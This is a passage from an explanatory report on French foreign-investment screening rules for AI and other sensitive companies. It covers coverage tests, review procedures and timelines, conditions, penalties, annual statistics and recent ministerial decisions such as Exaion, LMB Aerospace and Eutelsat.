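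The conditions for HR and payroll software matter to AI companies because most such products now run online, so they almost always store or transmit data. Read literally, Gide's version would exempt little more than programs that customers install on their own machines. McDermott's version excludes ordinary HR management without "dedicated hosting or storage", which might also exempt a standard online service that keeps all its customers' data together. It would be risky for a company that sells an AI recruitment tool to hospitals or defence contractors to rely on either version.

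Even when an activity does not meet the conditions, the rules apply only if it matches a sensitive activity listed in Article R. 151-3. An online payroll service for bakeries, for example, seems unlikely to match any of them.

The word "purely" also limits the exclusion for games and advertising. The rules don't cover a studio that uses AI to animate the characters in its games. If the studio adapts the same technology to train soldiers, the exclusion no longer applies, and the research may count as intended for defence.

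### Four invented companies

Suppose an American investor wants to buy 30% of the voting rights in each of four French companies. Each purchase exceeds the 25% threshold, so whether the rules cover it depends only on what the company does.

A Paris laboratory that trains large language models and sells access to businesses of all kinds is doing AI research in France. If it is also building a version for the armed forces or for hospital emergency departments, the intended use is fairly clear and the investor should file. If it has no such project, it is uncertain whether the rules apply. A general-purpose model could help a bank, a school or an army, so almost any ambitious laboratory might qualify under the Treasury's looser wording. Under the code's wording, the Treasury should need more definite evidence, such as a business plan that names the energy sector as a market. The investor should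 probably assume that the rules apply.

A firm in Lyon that resells a foreign company's model to shops and estate agents is outside the rules. It writes the user interface and handles the billing but trains nothing, so the AI entry does not apply. Its customers do no sensitive work, and their data would not endanger anyone who does. If the firm began to process patient records for hospitals, it could come under the rules because the data entry might then apply. Its status would be less clear if it fine-tuned the model for a police force. The work might count as research intended for a sensitive activity, and even if it did not, the finished tool might still be essential to the police.

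Several entries cover a Toulouse company that makes software for finding vehicles and gun positions in drone footage. The software may itself be war materiel, the company may hold defence secrets, and it may supply the defence ministry through a drone manufacturer. Even before its first sale, the company is covered because it does AI research for military use. Coverage would be less clear if the company made ordinary crop-mapping software and the army bought a standard licence. The contract entry would then apply only if the software fell into one of the listed defence categories, though a later project to adapt it for the battlefield would probably count as covered research.

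A colocation landlord rents out data-centre space with power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, including AI chips. It should be outside the rules, because a tenant's AI research does not count as the landlord's own. An investor in the business still needs to see the list of tenants, because the Treasury may decide that another entry applies if one is a defence contractor or an operator of vital importance. If the landlord bought its own chips and sold computing time, it would be processing its customers' data, and the rules might then cover it, depending on how sensitive the data was and whether an essential service relied on those machines.

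### Asking for a ruling in advance

A company or investor unsure whether the rules cover an activity can send the Treasury a "request for prior examination of an activity", which the Treasury has two calendar months to answer. The French company can apply by itself as soon as it is thinking of raising money, before it has found an investor. A foreign investor can also apply, but according to Jeantet it needs the French company's agreement. Applicants write in French and file through the Treasury's online platform.

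The ruling determines only whether the company's activity is covered. Jeantet found no equivalent way to ask the ministry whether two investors are acting in concert when the company is unlisted.

A ruling can help a start-up before a funding round. If the activity is covered, the start-up can warn non-European investors and make the deal conditional on approval. If it is not, the start-up can show them the ruling.

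Few applicants use the procedure. Gide reports that requests fell from 61 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while full applications rose from 327 to 384. The procedure was already unpopular in 2023, when Jeantet explained that an investor with a deal ready gets an answer sooner by filing a full application, because the ministry then has to say within 30 business days, or about six weeks, whether the investment is covered. Many investors seem to file one as a precaution, since 156 of the 323 decisions issued in 2025 concerned investments outside the rules.

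A ruling is even less attractive to an investor buying shares in a listed company. The investor may not want to reveal its plans by asking for the company's agreement, and the short notification at 10% gets a response within 10 business days anyway.

The quality of the Treasury's answer depends on what the applicant tells it. BCLP notes that, under the July 2025 guidelines, summary descriptions are not enough in applications for approval, and a request for a ruling presumably calls for the same detail. An AI company would do well to explain which models it trains itself, which it buys, who its customers are and where it keeps their data. If it later wins a defence contract or starts a new line of research, it should check again, because the Treasury will have ruled on its earlier activities.

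## How a review runs, from notification to penalty

The American fund from the earlier example holds 8% of the votes in a French AI company listed only on Nasdaq and wants to reach 12%. The company does covered work, so the fund has to notify the economy minister before it passes 10%. It may be free to buy about two weeks after notifying. If the minister wants a full review, the fund could wait more than four months.

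### The fast-track notification

The fund can file the notification itself or give its lawyers a written mandate to do so. The notification must be in French and goes to the Treasury by email, whereas full applications go through an online platform. The fund could file a full application from the start, but the Treasury recommends the notification in its guidelines, and it requires much less information.

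| Subject | What the investor discloses |
|---|---|
| The purchase | Its votes before and after; any securities, options or agreements that could bring it more; the information it must give the French markets regulator when it crosses a disclosure threshold; its reasons for buying |
| Its strategy | Its plans in general and in the company's sector, in France and the EU, with examples of past deals and how long it keeps its investments |
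| The French company | Its activities, products and services, its markets, and its main customers in France and the EU |
| The investor | Its identity, organisation chart and activities, and who in its chain of control took part in the decision or authorised it |

This list dates from July 2025, and the August 2026 texts added to it. Goubeaux and colleagues report new disclosure requirements but do not say what they are. The binding list is in the ministerial order of 31 December 2019, as amended, so an investor should work from the order until the Treasury updates its guidelines.

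The minister has 10 business days to react. The period starts the day the Treasury receives the file if it arrives by 5 pm on a weekday that is not a public holiday, and otherwise on the next business day. If anything is missing, the clock stops when the Treasury asks for it and restarts when the investor supplies it. The Treasury also checks whether the answers are detailed enough, so a vague description of the company's AI work could delay the fund by several days.

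If the minister does not object within the 10 days, the Ministère de l'Économie's December 2023 decree exempts the fund from applying for approval, so the fund can go ahead. According to a news item on Euronext's website, the government set the short deadline to avoid making it harder for companies to raise money on the markets.

The exemption is narrower than an approval. It does not establish whether the company's work is covered, so the next investor cannot rely on it. It also depends on the facts at the time of notification, so a fund that waited a year would be unwise to use it if the company had won its first defence contract in the meantime.

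If the minister objects, the Treasury sends the fund a letter. This is not a refusal, but the fund must then file a full application, and the time limits start again from the day it files.

### Buying and voting in the meantime

The fund must not go above 10% while it waits, whether during the 10 business days or a full review. It can keep its 8% and vote those shares, because nothing in the procedure freezes an existing stake. It can also buy another 2%, which would take it to exactly 10%.

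A buyer who negotiates with a single seller can sign a contract that takes effect only once the minister has cleared the purchase. This is harder on a stock exchange, where an ordinary order goes through within moments and the seller is anonymous. A fund that buys on Nasdaq therefore has to wait for clearance before placing its order, and the price may rise in the meantime.

### The two phases of a full review

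The full application covers the investor, the French company and the transaction in more detail. If several foreign investors take part in one deal, each must file its own application. Dechert reports that the online platform limits the length of answers and the size of attachments, which makes it awkward to describe a group with many subsidiaries.

A fund buying shares on the open market may know little about the target company's contracts. The Treasury accepts this to some extent, particularly in hostile takeover bids, but still expects the investor to supply whatever it can lawfully obtain. The Treasury can ask the company for the rest, and the company cannot refuse on grounds of professional or business secrecy. The Treasury does not pass confidential answers on to the investor.

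French Business Law's *Article R151-6 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* gives the minister 30 business days from receipt of the application to answer in the first phase. The minister can find that the investment is outside the rules, approve it unconditionally, or decide that it needs further examination to see whether conditions would be enough to protect national interests. The minister cannot expressly refuse the application at this stage, but if the minister doesn't answer in time, the law treats it as rejected.

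The second phase lasts up to 45 business days from the day the investor receives the decision to open it. It can end in unconditional approval, approval with conditions or refusal, and silence again means refusal. Together, the two phases can last up to 75 business days, or 15 weeks if there are no public holidays. If the minister opens the second phase early, the unused days of the first are not carried over. McDermott reports that the second phase nearly always takes the full 45 days.

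| Stage | Time limit | If the minister stays silent | Effect of a request for missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track notification | 10 business days | The investor can go ahead | The clock stops |
| First phase | 30 business days | Refusal | The clock stops |
| Second phase | 45 business days | Refusal | The clock keeps running |

An investor therefore needs to know which procedure applies before it treats silence as a favorable answer. The second-phase rule also puts pressure on the investor to reply quickly, because a slow reply uses up time the Treasury needs to settle the conditions.

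The minister does not have to follow the parties' timetable. According to McDermott's *French FDI review 2025* (2026), the screening office may speed up a file if the French company is in a proven emergency, but not merely because the investor would owe a contractual penalty for closing late. Insolvent companies have no special procedure, though the Treasury tries to decide before the commercial court chooses a buyer.

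### Who comments on the file

The Treasury consults the services that know the company's field, through the interministerial committee described earlier. For an AI company with military customers, these would normally include the defence procurement agency. For one that sold software to hospitals, the health ministry's security staff would be more relevant. The national cybersecurity agency might have an interest in either case.

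Under Regulation 2019/452, other EU member states can comment on the purchase if they think it may affect their own security or public order, or if they have useful information about the investor. The European Commission can issue an opinion if it thinks more than one member state may be affected. France must consider these views but makes the decision itself. The investor completes the EU form in English. This consultation does not extend the French time limits.

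This will change somewhat under the revised EU regulation, which the EU passed in June 2026, according to Goubeaux and colleagues. Dechert expects member states to have 18 months to adapt their rules. McDermott expects a first phase of 45 calendar days, about the same as the current 30 business days, and roughly 10 more calendar days for exchanges between governments. The Treasury may then have to wait for other states' comments before it shows the investor its proposed conditions.

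### Conditions and grounds for refusal

Article R. 151-8 of the code sets out the main purposes of conditions, which must be proportionate to the risk. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Purpose | Possible condition for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Keep the sensitive activity secure and running in France, and protect its information, including from foreign laws that could obstruct it | Run the model for the armed forces only on servers in France |
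| Keep knowledge and know-how in the company and stop others from capturing it | Keep the patents and the research team in the French company |
| Adapt the company's governance or the investor's use of its rights | Bar the investor's directors from meetings about defence work |
| Keep the authorities informed | Report each year on research and sensitive customers |

The minister can also make approval depend on the sale of some of the shares, or of a sensitive business, to a buyer the minister accepts. For a listed company, this could leave the investor with a smaller stake than it planned.

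The Treasury shows the investor the proposed conditions and lets it comment. The final version names the investor responsible for meeting them. That investor must have real decision-making power and money, and can't be a shell company created for the purchase. A senior manager at the French company usually acts as the contact between the investor and the state, but only the investor faces penalties if it breaks the conditions.

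Conditions can last a few years or as long as the investor keeps its stake. The investor can ask to change them if economic or regulatory circumstances shift unforeseeably, if the ownership changes, or if the conditions provide for a review. The minister has 45 business days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. The original conditions apply in the meantime. BCLP reports that the Treasury accepted seven of the eight requests it received in 2024.

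Under Article R. 151-10, the minister must refuse authorisation if conditions would not be enough to protect public authority, public order, public security or national defence. In assessing the risk, the minister can consider the investor's ties to a foreign government, such as state shareholders, subsidies, or a law that obliges the investor to hand over information. These ties do not automatically lead to a refusal.

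The minister may also refuse because of the investor's own conduct, in three situations:

- There is a serious presumption that the investor is likely to commit one of a list of offences, which includes money laundering, corruption, terrorism, tax fraud and espionage.
- A court has finally convicted the investor of such an offence in the five years before the application.
- In the same five years, the minister has fined the investor under the screening rules, or the investor has seriously and persistently ignored the minister's orders.

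An express refusal must include reasons, but an investor refused by silence receives none. This is a weakness in the procedure for an investor that wants to know whether a different deal would be acceptable.

If the minister approves, the investor must complete the deal within a reasonable time and without any important change, or the approval lapses. After completion, the investor has two months to report the date, the amount paid and the new division of the capital.

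### Closing without approval

If an investor buys without the approval it needed, the contract is void under Article L. 151-4. The contract is also void if the investor should have used the fast track but filed nothing. Forgetting to file is no defence, though the Treasury takes good faith into account when it decides how to respond.

The minister can order the investor to apply for approval, to undo the purchase at its own expense or to modify it. French Business Law's *Article R151-13* adds that this may include transferring shares, or a sensitive business, to someone else. If national interests are at risk, the minister can also impose interim measures. French Business Law's *Article L151-3-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* lists four:

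- suspending the votes attached to the shares that needed approval;
- stopping or limiting dividends on those shares;
- freezing the company's sensitive assets temporarily;
- appointing a representative inside the company who can block decisions that threaten national interests.

Losing votes would defeat much of the American fund's purpose in buying the shares. The last two measures fall more heavily on the French company, which has to pay the representative even though the investor broke the rules.

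An investor that breaks the conditions of an approval faces the same interim measures. The minister can also withdraw the approval, set a deadline for the investor to comply, or replace the broken conditions with other obligations, including the sale of the sensitive business.

Before using any of these powers, the minister normally gives the investor 15 days to respond. In an emergency, the minister can shorten this to five working days, according to French Business Law's *Article R151-11 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*. An investor that ignores an order may have to pay up to €50,000 for each day of delay, which could reach €5 million after 100 days.

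### How large a fine can be

The minister can fine an investor for buying without approval, obtaining approval by fraud, breaking conditions or disobeying an order. The maximum is the highest of three amounts: twice the irregular investment, 10% of the annual turnover of the company that does the sensitive work, and a fixed sum of €5 million for a company or €1 million for an individual.

Suppose a fund invests €100 million without approval in a French AI company with a turnover of €60 million.

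| Amount | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the investment | 2 × €100 million | €200 million |
| 10% of the French company's turnover | 10% × €60 million | €6 million |
| Fixed sum for a company | None | €5 million |

The maximum fine is €200 million. Turnover would raise it only if the French company had sales of more than €2 billion, which few AI companies have. The fixed sum matters for small deals. An investor that put €1 million into a start-up with little revenue could still face a fine of €5 million.

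The maximum fine is less certain when only part of an investor's purchase is above the threshold. Suppose the French company is worth €2.5 billion and the fund pays €100 million to go from 8% to 12%. If the irregular investment is the whole purchase, the maximum is €200 million. If it is only the shares above 10%, which cost €50 million, the maximum is €100 million. Article L. 151-3-2 does not specify which method to use. It does require the fine to be proportionate to the seriousness of the breach, so an investor that forgot a notification and reported itself should expect far less than the maximum.

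An investor that discovers it needed approval can ask the Treasury to regularise the purchase. The Treasury then applies the rules and facts as they stood when the investor bought the shares. Approval makes the void contract valid, but the minister can still fine the investor. Waiting is risky because the minister's power to issue orders never expires, and the only time limit on fines is a reasonable period.

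Criminal penalties are also possible if the minister files a complaint. Under Article 459 of the Customs Code, they include five years in prison, confiscation and a fine of one to two times the amount involved, which would be €100 million to €200 million in this example. Prosecutors have six years from the offence to bring a case.

### Challenging a decision

An investor has two months to challenge a decision, including a decision to object to a fast-track notification. It can ask the minister to reconsider or go to the administrative court for the area where the French company has its registered office. If it asks the minister first, the two months for going to court start again when the minister rejects the request, and two months of silence count as a rejection. An investor could therefore start its court case as late as six months after the decision.

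The code provides for full judicial review of orders and interim measures, so the court can change the minister's measure as well as annul it. This is much more useful to an investor that already owns the shares and has lost its voting rights than to one still waiting to buy, because the seller is unlikely to wait for a judgment, or the share price is likely to change before then. A prospective buyer may do better to withdraw its application, which it can do at any time before the decision, and propose a different deal.

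### The fund's two timelines

In this example, the American fund notifies the minister on 7 September 2026. The first column shows what happens if the minister does not object. The second covers an objection, one request for missing information and a second phase that takes the full 45 days. The dates leave out French public holidays and count from the day after each filing or decision, which is the cautious method.

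| Date | Cleared on the fast track | Sent to a full review |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 September 2026 | The fund emails its notification before 5 pm | The fund emails its notification before 5 pm |
| Friday 18 September | No reply | The minister objects |
| Monday 21 September | The tenth business day ends | The fund is preparing a full application |
| Tuesday 22 September | The fund can pass 10% | The fund must stay at or below 10% |
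| Monday 5 October | | The fund files the full application |
| Monday 19 October | | The Treasury asks for more detail on the company's research, and the clock stops |
| Monday 26 October | | The fund replies, and the clock restarts after a loss of five business days |
| Tuesday 24 November | | On the last day of the first phase, the minister opens the second |
| Thursday 28 January 2027 | | On the last day of the second phase, the minister approves with conditions |
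| Monday 1 February | | The fund buys the shares and passes 10% |
| Thursday 1 April | | Deadline for reporting the completed purchase |

The fast track takes 15 days and the full review more than 20 weeks. If the minister had sent nothing by the end of 28 January, the fund would have had to treat its application as refused.

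## What the ministry has allowed, conditioned and refused

Investors and companies sent the Treasury 418 filings in 2025. *M&A and Foreign Investment Control* (Lê Horovitz and Ghedira, 2026) reports 105 for 2014, the year of the Montebourg decree. The Treasury publishes totals every year but names few of the companies, so its figures show how often the minister imposes conditions but reveal very little about what they are.

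### What the yearly figures count

The 2024 figures and most of the 2023 figures come from the Direction générale du Trésor's annual report, *Contrôle des Investissements Etrangers en France*. The number of authorisation requests in 2023 comes from Norton Rose Fulbright. Gide reports the Treasury's results for 2025, as does Le Monde Informatique's *Bercy resserre les garde-fous autour des technologies stratégiques*.

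| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings | 309 | 392 | 418 |
| Authorisation requests (full applications) | 272 | 327 | 384 |
| Requests for an advance ruling and fast-track notifications | 37 | 65 | 34 |
| Investments within the rules, as a share of decisions on authorisation requests | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Approvals with conditions, as a share of investments within the rules | 44% | 54% | 49% |
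| Number of approvals with conditions | About 60 | 99 | About 82 |

The 418 filings in 2025 consisted of 384 authorisation requests, 30 requests for an advance ruling and 4 fast-track notifications. The Treasury issued 323 decisions on authorisation requests that year and found that 167 of the investments fell within the screening rules. The 49% with conditions is a share of those 167, or about 82 investments. That is about a quarter of the 323 decisions and about a fifth of all filings.

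The number of requests the Treasury decides in a year differs from the number it receives. In 2024 it decided 337 and received 327, so it must have decided some left over from 2023. In 2025 it received 61 more than it decided. Some of those investors will have withdrawn, and others were presumably still waiting for a decision at the end of December.

The share of approvals with conditions has fluctuated rather than risen steadily. Skadden's *French Authorities Release 2025 Annual Report and Update Guidelines on FDI Rules* (2025) gives 53% for 2022, and the share was then 44%, 54% and 49%. The number of companies under conditions still grows every year, because new conditions add to existing ones.

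The Treasury issued 49 advance rulings in 2024 and found the company's work outside the rules in 73% of them, compared with 46% of decisions on full applications. Companies probably ask for a ruling when they are unsure whether the rules apply, while an investor buying an arms manufacturer has no reason to ask.

According to the annual report, conditional approvals in 2024 took about 56 business days on average, 19 fewer than the 75-day limit. This fits McDermott's observation that the second phase nearly always runs for its full 45 days, provided the first phase often ends early. Files on companies in court-supervised restructuring took 20 business days on average.

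### Research in critical technologies

Research and development accounted for 11% of authorisations in 2025 (about 18 investments), down from 14% in 2024 (about 25). This category is mostly research in the critical technologies, including AI, but it also covers research on dual-use goods.

The fall may not mean that foreign investors are buying fewer research companies. The Treasury puts companies that do more than one kind of covered work in a separate "mixed" category, which grew from 22% to 29%. An AI company that does research and also supplies the armed forces would be mixed. In a separate count, the Treasury found 44 investments in 2024 that the rules covered because of critical-technology research, up from 27 in 2021. The 44 is well above the 25 in the research category, most likely because it includes mixed companies.

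The minister attached conditions to 27 of those 44 investments (61%), compared with 52% of the other 138 authorised that year. The conditions on research companies were mainly meant to keep the research funded and protect the resulting know-how, including intellectual property. A foreign buyer of an AI laboratory should therefore expect to promise to keep spending on research and not to move the patents.

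The technologies that came up most often in 2024 were biotechnology, cybersecurity and semiconductors. The report gives no separate figure for AI, and the Treasury may have counted some AI work under cybersecurity or health.

Few officials are available to look at such research. The Treasury's screening office had seven staff in 2025, according to Jolivet and de Lépinau, or one for about every 55 authorisation requests. The research ministry's security service, which the Treasury consults on civilian research, handled around 50 files in 2024 with a fifth of one official's time, less than one working day per file. The service can ask universities and other research bodies for help, but it has very little time to work out what a new kind of model might be used for.

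### Who the investors are

Non-European investors made up 67% of the ultimate investors in 2025, compared with 65% in 2024 and 69% in 2023. The ultimate investor is the one at the top of the buyer's chain of control. The Treasury counts a buyer as non-European if a European and a non-European investor control it jointly. The largest groups in 2024 came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

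The remaining third were European. The percentage triggers don't apply to them, so the August 2026 change doesn't affect this part of the ministry's work.

Half of the investors in 2025 were financial, up from 44% a year earlier, and most of these were private equity firms. Industrial companies made up 27% and individuals 23%. A fund is less likely than an industrial rival to want a company's technology for its own use, but it normally sells its holdings after some years, and the next buyer may be a rival.

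### What four notifications a year suggest

Investors sent four fast-track notifications in each of 2024 and 2025, about 1% of filings. These concerned French companies listed in the EU or the EEA, most of which are listed in Paris. Far fewer French companies are listed only on the exchanges that the August 2026 decree added.

A rough calculation suggests the effect could be small. Suppose that for every 20 French companies that do covered work and are listed in the EU, one is listed only outside it. If investors passed 10% equally often in both groups, the change would add one notification every five years. American funds probably invest more heavily in companies listed on Nasdaq than in those listed in Paris, but even if investors passed 10% ten times as often in companies listed only outside the EU, the change would add only two notifications a year.

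The change could still matter for individual companies, such as a French AI developer listed in New York in which an American fund is building a stake. But few investors will have to deal with it, and it is unlikely to add much to the ministry's workload.

### Refusals

The minister refused six investments between 2022 and 2024, a number the Treasury first disclosed in July 2025, according to Dechert. In 2023 and 2024 alone, the minister approved more than 300 investments covered by the screening rules, so well under 2% of decisions were refusals.

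The six do not include investors who gave up. The Direction générale du Trésor says several withdrew before a refusal, or because they expected difficulty going ahead on the minister's conditions, but it does not say how many. An investor may also give up before filing. In 2021 the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard was considering a €16 billion bid for the supermarket group Carrefour. The economy minister announced that he would refuse it to protect food security, and no application followed.

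The best-known refusal came in 2020, when the ministry blocked the investment firm Ardian's agreed sale of Photonis to the American group Teledyne for about €500 million. Photonis makes image sensors and night-vision equipment and supplied parts for French nuclear submarines. Members of the National Assembly's defence committee had warned that under American ownership its technology could fall under US arms-export rules, which would let the US government decide where France could sell it. After the refusal, the Luxembourg fund HLD bought Photonis for 25% less. The company, now called Exosens, listed in Paris in June 2024, so non-European investors can again buy shares in it, subject to the 10% trigger.

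Lê Horovitz and Ghedira count Photonis among the six recent refusals, but it came too early to be one of them. One of the six is the 2023 refusal to let the American company Flowserve acquire Segault and Velan SAS, the French subsidiaries of the Canadian group Velan. Segault makes valves for civil nuclear reactors and for French nuclear submarines. Two French nuclear companies, Framatome and TechnicAtome, bought it in March 2025. Both refusals eventually led to a sale to a buyer the minister found acceptable, but the seller of Photonis lost about €125 million.

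### Exaion: an American owner and a French board

None of these refusals concerned a company whose main business was AI. The closest case among the ministry's better-known decisions is its approval of the sale of Exaion on 20 February 2026. Exaion, a former subsidiary of the French electricity company EDF, provides high-performance computing, secure cloud services and data hosting. High-performance computing means using many processors together on one large calculation, which is also how developers train AI models.

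The American group Mara was buying 64% of Exaion. The risks were that Exaion's services might be interrupted and that France might lose control over the company's sensitive assets, which for a company of this kind would include machines and customer data.

The minister approved the sale on condition that a French investor joined Mara. NJJ, the holding company of the telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel, took a stake in Mara's French company, and French investors appoint most of the board. Mara also made commitments about keeping the business running and about control of the sensitive assets.

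An owner with 64% of a company would normally choose its directors. Mara has most of the economic interest but cannot use the board to order, for example, a move of the servers to Texas. A French board is less able to stop engineers and managers from sharing technical information with the parent company, though other commitments may prevent it. It also matters whether NJJ can sell its stake and to whom, but the letters in which investors accept such commitments are secret.

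The minister had used a similar arrangement three weeks earlier for Biogaran, the leading French producer of generic medicines. He let the British fund BC Partners buy it, but Bpifrance, the state investment bank, took 15% and a seat on the board. Bpifrance is a public body with a public purpose, whereas NJJ is a private investor whose interests may later diverge from the state's.

### LMB Aerospace: a golden share

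LMB Aerospace, based in Corrèze in central France, makes the electric fans that cool equipment on the Rafale fighter jet. Its owner, the French investment firm Tikehau Capital, entered exclusive talks in February 2025 to sell it to the American group Loar. No French fund had made an offer. Jolivet and de Lépinau urged the government at the time not to allow the sale without firm guarantees.

France risked losing a supplier its armed forces rely on if Loar moved production or stopped honouring defence contracts. Lê Horovitz and Ghedira describe the supplier as strategic but not irreplaceable, which may explain why the minister accepted an American owner. He approved the sale on 28 January 2026. Loar has to keep the supplier's activities in France, including the Corrèze site, protect critical capabilities and maintain the defence contracts.

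The state also received a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over certain company decisions. It is held by the agency that manages the state's shareholdings. The state can use it to stop a factory closure when the company proposes it, whereas an ordinary condition lets the minister punish the investor after the closure, if officials find out. A golden share is therefore a stronger protection against large, formal decisions such as selling a site, but it does little against gradual changes that need no formal decision, such as not replacing engineers who retire.

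In 2023 the government allowed the American group Heico to buy Exxelia, which makes components for aircraft and defence, but kept a golden share. Members of parliament had called on it to refuse the sale.

### Eutelsat: a refusal to a Swedish fund

Eutelsat is a European satellite operator with more than 30 satellites in high orbit and over 600 in its low-orbit OneWeb network. It wanted to sell a majority stake in its passive ground infrastructure (antennas and connecting equipment) to a fund run by the Swedish firm EQT. The sale would have raised about €550 million to reduce Eutelsat's debt and help finance OneWeb, which competes with SpaceX's Starlink.

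At the end of January 2026 the minister refused the sale of the ground stations. They carry military as well as civilian communications, and Eutelsat works for the French army under a ten-year agreement worth up to €1 billion. The government feared that a new owner would have access to communications and gain technical control of the stations, and that service might not continue in a crisis. It said it objected to the sale of these assets, not to the buyer's quality or nationality.

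This is believable, since EQT is from an EU country and the minister approved two American buyers at about the same time. The sale he refused would also have raised money for Eutelsat, whose largest shareholder was the French state, with nearly 30%.

The refusal cost Eutelsat the €550 million, and investors reacted badly. The company pointed out that it would avoid a technically risky separation and would not have to pay rent for its own ground stations. On 11 February it announced about €1 billion in state-guaranteed financing from France's export credit agency for an order of 340 Airbus satellites. This helped with the satellite network that the sale was meant to support, though it did not simply replace the sale proceeds.

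### What the three decisions have in common

Lê Horovitz and Ghedira see a pattern in these cases. They think the minister refuses a sale when the asset is critical and hard to replace, and otherwise approves it with a French partner, a golden share or a seat on the board. The three decisions fit this pattern, but three is a small number to base a rule on. The code's test is whether conditions would be enough to protect national interests, and a condition that keeps a fan factory open is easier to write than one that reliably controls who can listen in at a ground station.

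The economy minister, Roland Lescure, described his approach in similar terms when the deputy Plassard asked him about the three companies in a February 2026 parliamentary question, *Investissements étrangers en France*. He said the state could block a deal, allow it, or impose "extremely strict" conditions, as it had for LMB and Exaion. The cases led to a review by three deputies, including Plassard, and to two bills in March.

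All three buyers were seeking a majority stake or a whole business, so the minister could review the sales under rules that had existed for years. The 10% trigger played no part, and the government's most heavily discussed decisions of 2026 would have been the same without the August change.

### How France compares with the rest of the EU

Governments across the EU attach conditions much less often. Gide reports that, of the cases they formally screened in 2025, EU countries approved 87% unconditionally, approved 9% with conditions and prohibited about 1%. Investors withdrew the other 3%. The French share with conditions, 49%, is more than five times as high. Prohibitions seem to be about as rare in France as elsewhere.

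The two percentages are reasonably comparable, because both exclude investments found not to need screening. In 2023, EU countries received 1,808 applications and formally screened 56% of them, which is close to the share of French decisions that concerned investments within the rules. Even counting decisions on investments outside the rules, France imposed conditions in 25% of its decisions.

France accounts for a large share of the EU's conditional approvals. In 2023, EU countries attached conditions to 10% of formally screened cases, or roughly 100, and France gave about 60 conditional approvals. The French number includes purchases by European investors, which the EU number may not. If about a third of the 60 involved European investors, France would still account for around 40% of the EU's conditional approvals. Without France, the EU average would be below 10%.

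The French minister may impose mild conditions, such as an annual report, where another government would simply approve the purchase, so a high share of conditional approvals does not necessarily mean strict screening. French officials have complained that the conditions are too general.

### Whether investors keep their promises

Until 2023, the state had no organised system across most ministries for checking whether companies met their conditions. SISSE, the economic-security service, set one up that year after finding gaps. About 500 companies were under conditions when Jolivet and de Lépinau reported in May 2025. SISSE organises about 100 checks a year and aims to cover every company every five years. In 2024, 90% of the checks included a visit to the company.

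An AI laboratory could lose its research team or replace its main product twice in the five years between visits. SISSE may also miss this five-year target as the number of companies grows. If the minister adds about 80 companies a year and few conditions expire, SISSE would have about 740 companies to check after three years and would need to make almost 150 checks a year to keep to its schedule.

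The defence procurement agency (DGA) checks its own suppliers more often. It made 70 visits in 2024 for about 200 active commitment letters, which set out an investor's conditions. At that rate, it would check each letter about once every three years. It also makes around 1,000 visits a year to defence companies, so its officials are more likely to notice changes. An AI company that works for the armed forces can therefore expect closer supervision than one that works for hospitals.

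Between visits, ministries rely on investors' annual reports. The screening office considers these reports inadequate, according to McDermott, and is thinking about a standard format. The reports should explain how the investor has met each condition and how the company's list of sensitive customers has changed. If a report is vague, the ministry may not learn of a problem until the next visit, which could be years later.

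Officials who gave evidence to the deputies Jolivet and de Lépinau were satisfied that investors were complying, but the deputies could not check this because the commitment letters are secret. They also found that the letters contain no indicators, such as dates or figures, that an auditor could use. A condition to "maintain activity in France" is hard to enforce if nobody has specified how many engineers or how much production that means. The research ministry's security service told the deputies that the conditions have little binding force on foreign investors.

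Some conditions are much tighter. The DGA described one case in which a German investor agreed to see only how much money went in and out of the French company it had bought, and nothing about the company's work. The deputies heard of no other case like it.

A condition can also take years to carry out. When the Finnish company Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016, it was supposed to sell the submarine-cable business, Bpifrance told the deputies. The French state completed its purchase of that business in November 2024.

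There is some evidence that investors take their conditions seriously. The eight who asked the minister to change them in 2024 did so, on average, two years and ten months after completing the purchase, and would have had little reason to ask if they felt free to ignore them. The minister rejected one request because the change would have done too much harm to an activity essential to public security. He also revised one set of conditions on his own initiative after the company's chain of control changed. However, investors who ignore their conditions don't file requests, and the Direction générale du Trésor's report on 2024 explains the penalty procedure but doesn't give the number of breaches found or fines imposed.

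Parliament has not filled the gap. Since 2019, four senior members of the two chambers have had the power to question ministers about screening and to inspect files. By 2023 they had held no hearings under this power, and Jolivet and de Lépinau found that they had carried out no inspections either. The law bars them from inspecting investments on which the minister may still have to take a decision. The minister can take new decisions for as long as an investor is under conditions, so the four members cannot inspect these cases, which are the ones that most need checking.

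## Why the government acted, and what it may cost French companies

In a statement quoted by Joubioux, the prime minister's office presented the August decree as a precaution against national security threats that could come from "opportunistic" non-European stakes in French companies listed outside the EU. Patton reports that the government also cited geopolitical tensions and the need to protect critical technologies.

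"Opportunistic" had a fairly clear meaning in 2020, when the pandemic had made shares cheap. It fits 2026 less well. *Pasqal shares leap as French quantum firm makes Nasdaq debut* (Marchandon, 2026) describes a broad, AI-linked technology boom that month. The government now seems to mean any stake an investor builds without the state knowing, whatever the price. Neither Joubioux nor Patton reports an example of such a purchase.

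A stronger argument for the decree is that it treats companies consistently wherever they are listed. A French laboratory is just as sensitive whether its owner's shares trade in New York or Paris. Before August, a company that wanted to spare its American shareholders a filing at 10% had a small reason to avoid listing in Paris. The decree removed that reason, although a company can probably still escape the 10% trigger by placing itself under an American parent.

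### The three deputies and their report

The decree came out during a wider review of French policy. In February 2026 the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told the National Assembly that the prime minister wanted to revisit the screening doctrine. Lescure was answering Plassard, and he assigned the review to Plassard and two other deputies, Jean-Louis Thiériot and Charles Rodwell. They were to consider whether to adapt or widen the rules, particularly for new sectors, and whether to seek changes at European level too. Lescure's answer did not mention French companies listed abroad.

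The immediate cause was the sale of LMB Aerospace to Loar. The sale had drawn protests from the left and the right, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Le gouvernement annonce des assises et une doctrine sur la sécurité économique* (2026), an AFP report. Plassard complained to Lescure that SISSE, the economic-security service, had the equivalent of only 70 full-time staff. He also pointed out that fines were capped at €18,000 under the "blocking statute", a 1968 law that restricts the disclosure of sensitive business information to foreign authorities.

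The deputies delivered their report, *La sécurité économique de la France*, to the prime minister in mid-July, according to Intelligence Online's *Espionnage industriel* (2026). Lescure spoke at its presentation on 21 July. The deputies thought the French system well equipped but wanted a "radical" change of posture, towards a more offensive approach. Their main recommendations, as Lecourrier.vn reports them, were mostly about other things than screening:

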